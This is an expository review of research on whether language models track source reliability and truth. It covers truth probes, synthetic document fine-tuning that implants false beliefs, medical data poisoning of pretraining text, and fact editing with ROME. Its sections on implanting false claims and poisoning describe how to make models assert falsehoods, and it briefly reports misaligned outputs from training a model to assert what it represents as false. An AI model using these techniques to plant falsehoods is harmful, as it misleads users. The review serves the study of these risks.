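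If labels speed up training by identifying better documents, we might expect quality ratings to do the same. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses sped up training but quality ratings did not. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) then found that the ratings had been too coarse. A label with three quality levels had no effect, but a model trained with a finer score needed only 60 billion tokens to match normal training on 100 billion. The scores measured educational value rather than accuracy, and the dataset already excluded low-scoring pages, so these results are weak evidence about whether models favour reliable sources.

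In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels could also make models worse at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short stretch of text. A model trained with source labels might therefore be worse at judging unlabelled text. Developers have still adopted the method. Every training document for the released model described in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) began with a label that gave details such as its content type, language and source.

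These pretraining studies measured efficiency and general performance, but not what happens when sources disagree. Researchers could test this directly by adding two invented websites to labelled pretraining text and making only one agree with independent records about thousands of people. The sites would give different birth years for Marta Velling equally often, and no other document would support either year. If the model gave a higher probability to the year from the site that matched the records when the question named no source, and its preference switched when the researchers swapped the sites' records, it would have learned from the sites' agreement with other text.

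## Do models infer whether the document they are reading is truthful?

Readers can judge a page's reliability from its claims, even without knowing its source. If a page about Marta Velling begins by placing Paris in Italy, readers will put less trust in the birth year it gives for her. A language model could similarly compare a document's early claims with facts learned in training, then adjust its predictions for the rest. Small models learn to do this when trained on synthetic text in which each document is either all true or all false. Large models also assign lower probability to the right answer after false statements, but it is unclear whether they do so for the same reason.

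### Grouping writers into personas

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, imagined an encyclopedia in which each article was written by one of three types of author with different beliefs. To predict the rest of an article, a model has to work out which type of author wrote it. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such artificial articles. A linear probe could recover the author type from the network's activations, and about a third of the articles the network generated fitted each type.

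*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to truth. It defines a persona as a group of writers whose texts share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. Although no writer is right about everything, a model might learn that the BBC and the New York Times write alike and hold similar beliefs, then treat a similar source as likely to be truthful on a new subject. Under this persona hypothesis, a model infers the persona from the text so far and continues the text to match it. The model can infer a truthful persona only if the truthful writers in its training text have something in common.

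The researchers tested Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a probe to predict, from Alpaca's activations as it processed a question, whether its answer would be truthful. The best probe had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 65%, better than guessing. The score was highest once the model had processed the whole question.

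Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detected the question's style or its false assumptions. It might also have detected which questions are difficult for Alpaca. Differences between topics don't fully explain the result, because the probe did better than chance within five of the six largest categories.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the questions, with either truthful or untruthful answers, and tested it on the rest. The questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality shouldn't help with a question about climate. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers, including results on a separate set of misconceptions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests.

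| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO (ordinary questions) | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Training Alpaca to answer ordinary questions did not make it more truthful, so the gain in truthfulness did not come from learning the question-answering format. Fine-tuning on 20% of the questions worked as well as fine-tuning on 80%, which fits the idea that training selected a persona the model already had.

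However, Joshi and colleagues point out that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could score well by learning to reject the question's premise. The BIG-bench results don't rule this out. The rise from 54.2% to 59.4% is well within the margin of error of about 10 points, although the fall to 30.7% is not.

### Truth as agreement within a group

Joshi and colleagues tested whether personas have to exist in the training text by training small transformers on equations attributed to artificial authors. Each operator had a "true" and a "false" meaning. One operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. Every equation began with a symbol for its author.

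In one version of the text, two authors used the true meaning of every operator at least 80% of the time, and two others used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each author was truthful about a different set of operators, so no author was truthful in general. The researchers trained a probe on half of the operators to predict whether the model's answer would be true, then tested it on the other half. The probe did better when the text contained a group of generally truthful authors.

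In a second experiment, some authors never used the fourth of four operators. When the training text contained a truthful persona, the model predicted that those who were truthful about the first three operators would also be truthful about the fourth, and that untruthful authors would get it wrong. Without a truthful persona, the model predicted that even the most truthful of these authors would get the fourth operator wrong, because the most similar author in the training text got it wrong.

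The models seemed to work out both answers before choosing one. Just before the answer, probes could recover the true answer with 92% to 100% accuracy and the false answer with 79% to 96% accuracy, whoever the author was. Accuracy on answers to unrelated operations was at most 48%.

But nothing in these equations made one meaning true. In the first experiment, both meanings added a random constant to the sum of the two numbers, and the researchers simply called one of them true. The models learned that certain authors agree with one another across operators, whether those authors were in the truthful group or the untruthful one. Conspiracy websites that share beliefs could form a persona in the same way. The experiment shows that models can track which group an author belongs to, but not that they favour the group that is right.

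The task is also easier in this setup than in real text because the author's symbol appears in every equation, both meanings are about equally hard to compute, and truthful authors agree on nearly everything.

### How much one hidden bit saves

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, asks whether a model would track truth without clues from style or authorship. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that, in natural text, true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat.

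The researchers reduce a document to four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An example is "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". A share ρ of documents are true, with both attributes correct. In the rest, both attributes are chosen at random from n possibilities. The hidden bit is whether the document is true.

Suppose that a model has memorised the correct attributes and has to predict the second one. If it ignores the hidden bit, it should give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ over all n attributes. If it knows the bit, it can be certain in a true document and treat all attributes as equally likely in a false one. For large n, the losses are:

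| Document | Share | Loss without the bit | Loss with the bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | ρ | log(1/ρ) | 0 |
| False | 1 − ρ | log n + log(1/(1 − ρ)) | log n |

The average saving is therefore

H(ρ) = ρ log(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log(1/(1 − ρ))

The saving per document is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures the uncertainty about whether a document is true. It is 1 bit when half of the documents are true, about 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all are.

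The model has to infer the hidden bit from the first pair, which is easy once it has memorised the facts. With 512 attributes, a false document gives the correct attribute by chance only 1 time in 512, so a match almost always means the document is true.

Inferring whether a document is truthful would be just as useful if the false documents were coherent, because a model that had learned both the true and the false system would still need to know which one a document followed.

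### How one layer can compare a claim with memory

A one-layer transformer can infer the bit in a simple way. In a simplified model, each token has its own input slot and output slot in the activations. The layer transforms the tokens so far, averages the results, and adds the average to the current token's activations. It then normalises the activations by dividing them by their overall length, and uses the values in the output slots as scores for the next token.

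For the document about France, the trained layer does the following:

1. When it processes "capital of France", it adds to the output slot for "Paris", the expected attribute, and subtracts from the input slot for "capital of France".
2. When it processes the attribute in the text, it does the reverse. It subtracts from that attribute's output slot and adds to the input slot of the subject to which the attribute belongs.
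3. If the text gives "Paris", the additions and subtractions fall on the same slots and cancel. If it gives "Rome", they fall on four different slots and remain.
4. When it processes "Churchill's nationality", it adds to the output slot for "British". Normalisation then divides all the activations by their length. After a true first pair the length is smaller, so "British" keeps a higher score and gets more probability.

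Let α₁ and β₁ be the sizes of the changes to the input and output slots in step 1, and α₂ and β₂ the sizes in step 2. The combined contribution of the first pair is then

−α₁ [subject] + α₂ [subject that the stated attribute belongs to] + β₁ [expected attribute] − β₂ [stated attribute]

Its squared length is smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ when the stated attribute is the expected one. If all four sizes are 1, the squared length is 0 for a match and 4 for a mismatch.

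A false first pair also leaves a competing answer. If the text gave "Rome", nothing cancels the addition to "Paris", so "Paris" and "British" tie for the highest score in the idealised model.

Normalisation also lets a linear probe read the bit in this model. The researchers proved that no linear boundary can separate all the true and false pairs before normalisation, but that one can afterwards. Every token's activations include a fixed-size component that marks its position. Dividing by a smaller length leaves that component larger, so its size after normalisation indicates whether the first pair matched.

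"True" here means that the text matches the attribute the layer has memorised, which is the one that appeared most often with that subject in training. If most training documents gave Marta Velling's birth year as 1958, this mechanism would treat a page that gave the correct year, 1961, as unreliable.

### Models memorise first and separate true from false later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the weights of a one-layer model, including the attention weights, which determine how much each earlier token contributes. The text had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the documents were true.

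Within 1,000 batches of 128 documents, the model had memorised the correct attributes. But it predicted the correct second attribute with a probability close to 1 even in false documents, so it was not yet using the first pair as evidence that a document was false. After about 7,500 batches, a probe abruptly became able to separate true documents from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model began to assign the correct attribute a lower probability in false documents. By then it had trained on about a million documents, about 10,000 of them false.

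Making false documents rarer delayed the second phase but did not prevent it, even when only one document in a thousand was false. The theory predicts that the comparison mechanism should develop even when there are no false documents. It did in the simplified model, where attention was fixed so that every earlier token counted equally, and that model could then recognise false pairs after training only on true ones. But when the attention weights could change, the mechanism did not develop without false documents.

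The researchers attribute this to what attention learns. If every document is true, the first pair only adds noise when the model predicts the second attribute. Training therefore shifts attention to the current subject, and the model can no longer compare the first pair with its memory. Their analysis supports this account but does not explain why the mechanism persists when a few documents are false. A model may therefore need some false text in training to learn to recognise falsehoods in this way.

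A repeat of the experiment used English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple claims about things like where people were born and which languages they speak. Each false version swapped in another attribute of the same kind. True sentences were then paired with true ones, and false with false. Small transformers with two to nine layers again memorised the facts first and separated true from false later. By the end of training, the separation was nearly perfect in the final layer.

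Each model trained on only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show that a false birthplace would lower a model's confidence in a claim about someone's language. Because the researchers built the co-occurrence into the text, the result shows what a model can learn from such text, but not whether natural text has this structure.

### Does a large model do the same?

On CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak, Llama 3 8B assigned the correct completion of the next sentence a probability about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This is what we would expect if the model had inferred that the text was unreliable.

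They also tried to counteract the false context by steering the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations as it runs. They took the average activations for true and false sentences, μ(true) and μ(false), and changed the activations h at layer 11 of the model:

h′ = h + 3 (μ(true) − μ(false))

Pushing the model's activations towards "true", along the direction that separates true from false, tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects what the model predicts. But this does not show that false sentences make the correct answer less probable by moving activations along that direction, because pushing a model towards "true" might help regardless of what caused the error.

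Copying could also explain the effect of false context. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied models whose prompts contained several wrong answers to similar questions. It found that some attention heads in late layers, which move information between tokens, copied false information from the earlier answers. Disabling these heads reduced the harm from the wrong answers. The Llama test used sentences of one kind throughout, so the model might have copied a pattern of wrong languages without judging the text as a whole. A better test would put a false sentence about chemistry before a true one about languages.

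Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found effects largely confined to one topic. They replayed a conversation to Google's Gemma 3 27B in which a chatbot made strange claims about chakras and came to describe itself as a god. Gemma's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, but its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Its activations changed in a similar way. If the model had only one truth bit for the whole text, we would expect its general accuracy to fall more. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing a role, and a conversation with a chatbot may work differently from a document. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) also reports that relevant context usually changes truth representations more than random context does.

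Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the two phases in checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, a model trained on web text. The table shows how often the model completed facts correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe distinguished the two kinds of context. A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) | Probe score |
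|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

The effect of false context kept growing after the model had learned most of the facts, as the hypothesis predicts. But the effect and the model's knowledge of the facts began to rise at about the same time, and there was no abrupt second phase. The researchers suggest that this is because a real model's training keeps introducing new facts. They found no evidence that normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation developed gradually over many layers. Large models may therefore track something like the truth of their context, but probably not by the mechanism in the one-layer model.

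### Do false statements really occur together?

The hypothesis depends on false statements clustering in real documents. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this with *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels events by whether the text presents them as having happened. They treated the label for events that certainly did not happen as "certain-false" and found it on 2.09% of the events they counted. If these events were scattered at random, both events in a pair from the same article would be certain-false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high.

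But the label marks events that did not happen according to the text, not false statements. One example in the dataset is a sentence about a driver who braked and reversed the engine but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" gets the label, although the sentence may be true. The annotators judged events only from the text, without checking outside sources. An accurate article about a failed invasion or a cancelled concert could therefore contain more of these events than an article full of invented ones.

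The clustering therefore shows that some articles discuss more events that didn't happen than others do, but it isn't direct evidence that false claims occur together. Some of the clustering may come from the labelling rules. If an event certainly did not happen, annotators were supposed to give its preconditions the same label, which would spread the label among related events in the same article.

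The articles are also a poor place to look for falsehoods. In *MAVEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) collected them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles, though Ravfogel and colleagues call them news articles. About a third cover military conflicts, and others cover hurricanes, attacks and concert tours.

Even if the label did mark false statements, the clustering would be much weaker than in the toy model. Finding one labelled event in an article would raise the chance that another event has the label from about 2% to about 4%. At these rates, knowing one label would give only about 0.0003 bits of information about another, compared with 0.15 bits if all the labels in an article matched. A model could get more information by combining many statements, but still much less than from documents that are entirely true or entirely false.

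Better evidence comes from Dong and colleagues, who estimated the accuracy of 5.6 million websites. The most common estimate was about 80%, and 52% of the sites scored higher. All fifteen popular gossip sites they checked were in the bottom half. If accuracy varies between sites, false claims will cluster on the less accurate ones. For example, if half of all sites get 10% of their facts wrong and the other half get 40% wrong, the overall error rate is 25%. Two claims from different, randomly chosen sites would both be false 6.25% of the time, compared with 8.5% for two claims from the same site.

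These figures are for whole websites, so a site's errors could still be spread evenly over its pages. Some of the variation is probably noise, because the estimate for a site could be based on as few as five facts. Copied errors could also make a site look more accurate than it is, as in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*.

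## Can many consistent documents make a model believe something false?

Training a large model on tens of thousands of documents that all presuppose a false claim can make the model state the claim, reason from it and defend it. This works well for plausible claims and poorly for claims that contradict basic knowledge. It is less clear how much the documents' agreement with one another contributes, because documents that agree on a claim also repeat it.

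### Writing documents for a false world

This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning. In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues used it to implant 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3, a Meta chat model with 70 billion weights. They sorted the claims into four classes by how strongly the model's existing knowledge opposed them.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What the model already knew |
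|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing, because its training text was older |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports of what really happened |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical facts that conflict with the claim on inspection |
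| Egregious | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Basic science |

For each claim, the researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including background, reasons and consequences. A language model then listed document types, such as news articles and textbooks, came up with ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them once. This produced about 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each and cost about $80 per claim. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on the whole set.

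If the false claim were that Marta Velling was born in 1956, one document might be a profile for her fiftieth birthday in 2006 and another a list of 1978 graduates. The basic method therefore mixes repetition of the claim with other facts that support it. The false documents also have an advantage because the model sees them after pretraining, and almost nothing in the fine-tuning text contradicts them.

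### Using the claim and defending it

Slocum and colleagues define "belief depth" as how much an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from pretraining. They test whether the model applies the claim in related tasks and sticks to it when challenged, and whether its activations for the claim resemble those for true statements.

They compared synthetic documents with two methods that take less compute. One was a prompt asserting the claim, the most effective of 20 that Anthropic's Claude wrote. The other was AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model gives a new answer about a given subject.

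One of the false claims was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, when the usual temperature is 350 °F. The researchers tested whether models would apply this claim by asking for things like code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that had the claim in their prompt or had trained on the documents usually gave answers consistent with it. Weight editing often implanted one consequence of a claim without the others, and the edited models mostly failed these tests.

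Prompted models often gave up the false claim under pressure, whereas models trained on documents mostly kept to it unless it was egregious. The researchers applied pressure by telling the models that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking them to find the errors in a passage that made the claim, and having another model argue against them for four turns. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity, an egregious claim, used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

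Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. New evidence from a simulated web search had more effect, and belief in the false claim fell substantially when the search returned the true account. But for most classes of claim, a search that returned the false account raised an unmodified model's belief in the false claim by about as much, so the effect partly measures how readily models defer to search results.

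Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to use implanted claims. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) reports that models finetuned at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, often recalled a claim when asked directly but ignored it while carrying out a task. Recall improved when the researchers wrote documents about situations close to the test. For instance, a general statement about how European regulators like software to be written might not affect a programming task, but a document about that kind of programming might. This suggests that a model can learn a claim without connecting it to everything it bears on.

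### Agreement and direct statement

To find out which features of the documents matter, Slocum and colleagues started with a deliberately poor set. Its documents were inconsistent with the description of the false world, vague about the claim, and full of signs of machine writing, such as unfilled "[Name Here]" placeholders. Claude then made several revised versions of the set, each focused on fixing one kind of fault.

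Making the documents consistent with the description substantially raised the model's belief, and so did making them state its contents more directly. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

This result could mean that models use consistency, which here means agreement with the description of the false world. But the revisions could also have changed how often the training text stated each claim. If Claude changed a document's baking temperature from the true 350 °F to the false 450 °F, the training text gained a statement of the false claim and lost a statement of the true one. A model that only matched frequencies would also believe 450 °F more. Revising a document for consistency could also make it clearer, and a clearer document would probably contain fewer inconsistencies.

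A cleaner test would hold the direct statements fixed. Every document about Velling could say once that she was born in 1956. In one version, her ages and graduation dates would all fit that year, and in the other, each would imply a different birth year. If the model gave 1956 a higher probability after training on the first version than on the second, the difference could not be due to how often "1956" appeared.

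The results fit Krestnikov's finding that small models have no general preference for correct answers over coherent errors. All the documents for a claim come from one description, so their errors agree by design.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) come closer to holding quantity constant. They taught Qwen3.6-27B false outcomes for 12 recent events using two sets of training answers. They generated one set with a prompt that told the model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other set, the prompt described a world in which the outcome was true and explained what had followed from it. They then removed the prompts and trained on the answers. The two sets covered the same question templates at similar length.

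After either kind of training, the model stated the false outcome when asked. The difference was in its activations, which the researchers scored with a truth probe:

surviving belief in the truth = [mean score of true statements − mean score of false ones] / spread of scores on unrelated text

For most of the 12 events, the probe scored the false outcome as more true than the real one after the model was trained on the coherent story. Training on bare assertions left the model with more belief in the real outcome.

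This is some of the better evidence that supporting details help to implant a claim. But the two sets also differed enough in wording that a classifier that only counts words could tell them apart. The coherent story might have worked because its consequences supported the claim, or because answers written as if the story were true sounded more like ordinary statements of fact.

Among models trained on bare assertions, those that kept more belief in the truth also gave more misaligned answers (roughly, harmful or malicious ones) to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one question set. For 11 of the 12 events, training on the coherent story produced fewer such answers than training on bare assertions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues suggest that the misaligned answers come from training a model to assert what it still represents as false.

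### How many documents, and how different

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, belief was high for subtle claims and for events before the knowledge cutoff, at least on simple questions. Belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more documents.

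These are counts of documents about the claim, and each document may state the claim several times, so the numbers are not directly comparable with the counts of mentions in pretraining studies.

The researchers also reduced the number of different documents while keeping the amount of training fixed, so the model saw each document more often. For plausible claims, they could cut the number of documents substantially without reducing the model's belief. For one egregious claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when they replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000, each of which the model would have seen about twenty times.

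For a plausible claim, repeated copies worked about as well as new documents. We would expect this if belief depended mainly on how often the model saw the claim, though 2,000 documents may already contain most of the available support. For the egregious claim, new documents helped in a way that copies did not. They might have added supporting facts, or just enough variety to stop the model from memorising the text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

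Højmark and Scheurer found something similar when they kept the total at about 20.5 million training tokens. In several of their experiments, three passes through a smaller set of documents gave better recall and more change in behaviour than one pass through a larger set.

Slocum and colleagues' models generalised better when trained on more diverse documents, perhaps mainly because the claim appeared in more settings rather than because it had more support. Even the least diverse training text, which consisted of paraphrases of the original description, already contained reasons and consequences. The documents also worked better than plain explanatory text of the same total length.

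### Why prior knowledge resists

To predict which claims the model would believe after training, Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. They averaged the log probability of the false option for each claim and fitted an S-shaped curve relating that average to belief after training. On most tests the fit had an r² near 0.6, so the model's prior accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in belief. This estimate is rough because there were only 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted belief less well.

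A strong prior could come from frequency or from corroboration. The inverse-square law of gravity appears in a huge number of documents, and it has many consequences for planetary orbits, satellite launches and worked physics problems. Dustin Johnson's career move is reported much less often, and few other facts depend on it. A model's belief in the correct law of gravity may be hard to replace because the model has read the law so often, or because so many other facts would have to change with it.

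The four classes of claim don't distinguish between these explanations, because the egregious claims tend to contradict facts that are both common and well connected. The descriptions of the false worlds could also explain away some conflicts, for instance by giving a reason why the year is no shorter under inverse-cube gravity. A better experiment would pair true facts that appear equally often in pretraining text, one with many consequences and one with few, then try to overwrite both with the same number of documents. If the fact with many consequences were harder to overwrite, that would be direct evidence that a model holds a fact more firmly because other facts support it.

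Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, and the larger models believed the claims at least as much as the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from limited fine-tuning text, which might outweigh any protection from knowing more.

### Why the cited experts made no difference

Slocum and colleagues also changed the people and institutions in the documents. They made one version with well-known real names, another with believable invented names, and a third with no names or affiliations. Belief was about the same in each case.

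A further version replaced technical terms with everyday language, which lowered the model's belief on some tests. The largest drop was on a test in which the model reads full descriptions of the true and false worlds and picks one. Those descriptions are also technical, and the rewriting made many documents more generic, so this is weak evidence that models respond to an authoritative style.

This seems to conflict with implicit meta-learning, in which Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models learned more from definitions with a reliable tag. Three differences in design could explain the conflict:

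- Krasheninnikov and colleagues' fine-tuning taught the model which tag to trust, whereas the names in Slocum and colleagues' documents had only the reputations they brought from pretraining. A model may have learned that a university is prestigious without learning that text citing it tends to agree with other text.
- In the tag experiment, one model saw reliable and unreliable sources side by side. Slocum and colleagues gave each model documents with a single kind of source, and no document disputed the claim, so there was no disagreement for a source's reputation to settle.
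- Forty thousand documents may be too many for the source to matter. The effect of tags disappeared in one of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' own tasks when the model had plenty of direct evidence. Belief in the plausible claims was also near its maximum, which left little room for a better source to raise it.

The null result suggests that reputable names alone add little when thousands of documents already agree. A fairer test would divide a few thousand documents between two conflicting claims and give the more reputable names to one side.

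### Documents that announce that they are false

Even an explicit warning often failed to stop the model from believing false claims. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In a stronger version, the notice also identified which parts were wrong. Both versions reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on other claims. When asked whether the labelled documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false.

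The training loss probably explains this. Every document carries a warning, but the text after it still gives 450 °F as the temperature for baking cakes, so storing that temperature helps the model predict the text whether or not the warning is true. Nothing in the training text shows that claims with warnings are wrong in other documents, whereas Krasheninnikov and colleagues' question-and-answer documents showed this for claims with the unreliable tag.

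An instruction to pretend was much better at preventing the false belief. The researchers trained a model on chats that began with the false description, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to act as if it were true. When tested without these instructions, the model no longer showed the belief. A similar instruction in ordinary documents only partly prevented the belief.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the chat training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Alternatively, the model may have learned the claim less well because it could copy it from the description in its context. But the longer warning also contained a summary of the false world and didn't prevent belief in plausible claims, so copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

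### What the activations show

In one test of internal belief, Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers, then applied it to the implanted claims. In models trained on synthetic documents, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompting had much the same effect on the probe's results, although prompted models often gave up the claim when challenged. A standard probe therefore can't distinguish a lasting belief from one that depends on the prompt.

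The researchers then trained an adversarial probe specifically to catch implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, and also included 20 topics on which they had not trained the model. The implanted true claims were a control, because a probe that only detected recent or synthetic training text would wrongly flag them as false. They trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each topic.

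The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed every claim about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about events before the cutoff. The researchers found no single direction that both separated the missed claims from true statements and worked on other topics.

The probe flagging a claim does not prove that the model disbelieves it. When the researchers broke the probe's direction into simpler features, some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how ordinary a text was. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than normal web text, so the probe may partly have detected that the claims were unusual.

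*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely and counts terms such as "false" and "wrong". After a model was trained on documents about one false claim, few of these terms appeared when it stated that claim, but they still appeared for false claims it had not been trained on. The training had therefore changed how the model represented that claim without removing its general ability to register falsehoods.

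*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model trained to believe a claim might still be playing a role, or might believe the claim in some contexts and not in others. Even if researchers know which documents the model was trained on, they still have to check what it believes with the same uncertain methods they would use for any other model.

### Effects on the model's other knowledge

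Training a model on documents that treat a false claim as true can disturb its knowledge of what is real. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tests this by asking Qwen3-8B models whether various things are real or fictional. The score is the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. Training a separate model on 10,000 documents about each false claim lowered this score but hardly changed scores on three standard tests of ability. The damage may show up on this test because the documents treat an invented world as real.

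Probes on smaller Llama 3 models gave similar evidence. Training on a single egregious falsehood moved the probabilities for plainly true and plainly false statements closer together. But training on mathematics text moved them almost as much, so falsehood may not be the only cause. Training on the falsehood also sometimes raised the probabilities of claims that would follow from it, more consistently in a model with 3 billion parameters than in one with 8 billion.

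Implanted claims can also become too prominent. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained only on the synthetic documents brought up the claim in loosely related conversations, and that the claim was detectable in the models' activations on unrelated web pages. Mixing in web text reduced the problem, as did starting each synthetic document with a tag that the model was not trained to predict. Højmark and Scheurer left out the tag, and in some experiments the web text too, because they wanted models to act on the claim more often. Because of these side effects, an implanted claim is an imperfect substitute for a fact learned in pretraining.

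### False text in pretraining

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a widely used pretraining dataset, with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they scored as well as uncorrupted models on the usual medical benchmarks.

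For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% of the training text is 150 million tokens, more than seven times what Slocum and colleagues used to implant one claim. If the false text concentrates on a few subjects, it could exceed the accurate text on those subjects while remaining a negligible part of the whole. The medical result therefore doesn't require any special sensitivity to consistency. A test for that sensitivity would compare training on false documents that support one another with training on the same amount of false text from documents that contradict one another.

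Alber and colleagues also tested a defence that checks a model's output against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. This defence caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Because the knowledge graph is separate from the training text, the defence can catch a false claim even when the false documents in that text are all consistent with one another.

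## Are related facts from separate documents stored together or apart?

Language models often store a fact in a way that lets them answer only some of the questions it bears on. A model can learn that Marta Velling designed a certain bridge and still be unable to say who designed the bridge. But models can also draw one conclusion from thousands of separate documents when that conclusion helps to predict them all. If a model hasn't connected two facts during training, it can often still connect them while answering, by writing out the steps.

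### How a model recalls a single fact

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's activations separately. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed treating the feed-forward part as a memory made of keys and values. If x is a token's activations, its output is

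output = φ(x · k₁) v₁ + φ(x · k₂) v₂ + …

Each key k responds to a pattern in the input, and φ turns the strength of the match into a weight. The key's value v makes the tokens that usually follow that pattern more likely. A layer typically has about four times as many keys as each token has activations, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

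On the usual account, a model completes "Marta Velling was born in" in two stages. At the last token of her name, keys in the early and middle layers match "Marta Velling", and their values add stored information about her. Attention in later layers then copies the relevant part to the final token, where the model predicts "1961".

Much of the evidence for this account comes from causal tracing, a method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt and saves its activations, then runs it again with noise added to the subject's name, so that the model loses the answer. Restoring one saved activation at a time shows which of them bring the answer back:

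effect of an activation = P(answer | noise, activation restored) − P(answer | noise)

Among the feed-forward layers, the early and middle ones had the largest effects, at the last token of the subject. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) found a similar pattern in a two-layer toy model, where the first feed-forward layer mattered more than the second.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether they could change a fact at that point. Their method, ROME, treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns keys into values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the example of making a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". ROME takes the key k* that the prompt produces, finds a value v* that leads to "England", and adds a small change Δ to the weights so that

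(W + Δ) k* ≈ v*

These edits worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, as expected from the tracing. Ordinary fine-tuning was less precise. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, it changed the chosen fact every time but also made the model wrong on nearly 90% of prompts about neighbouring subjects.

### Does a fact have one location?

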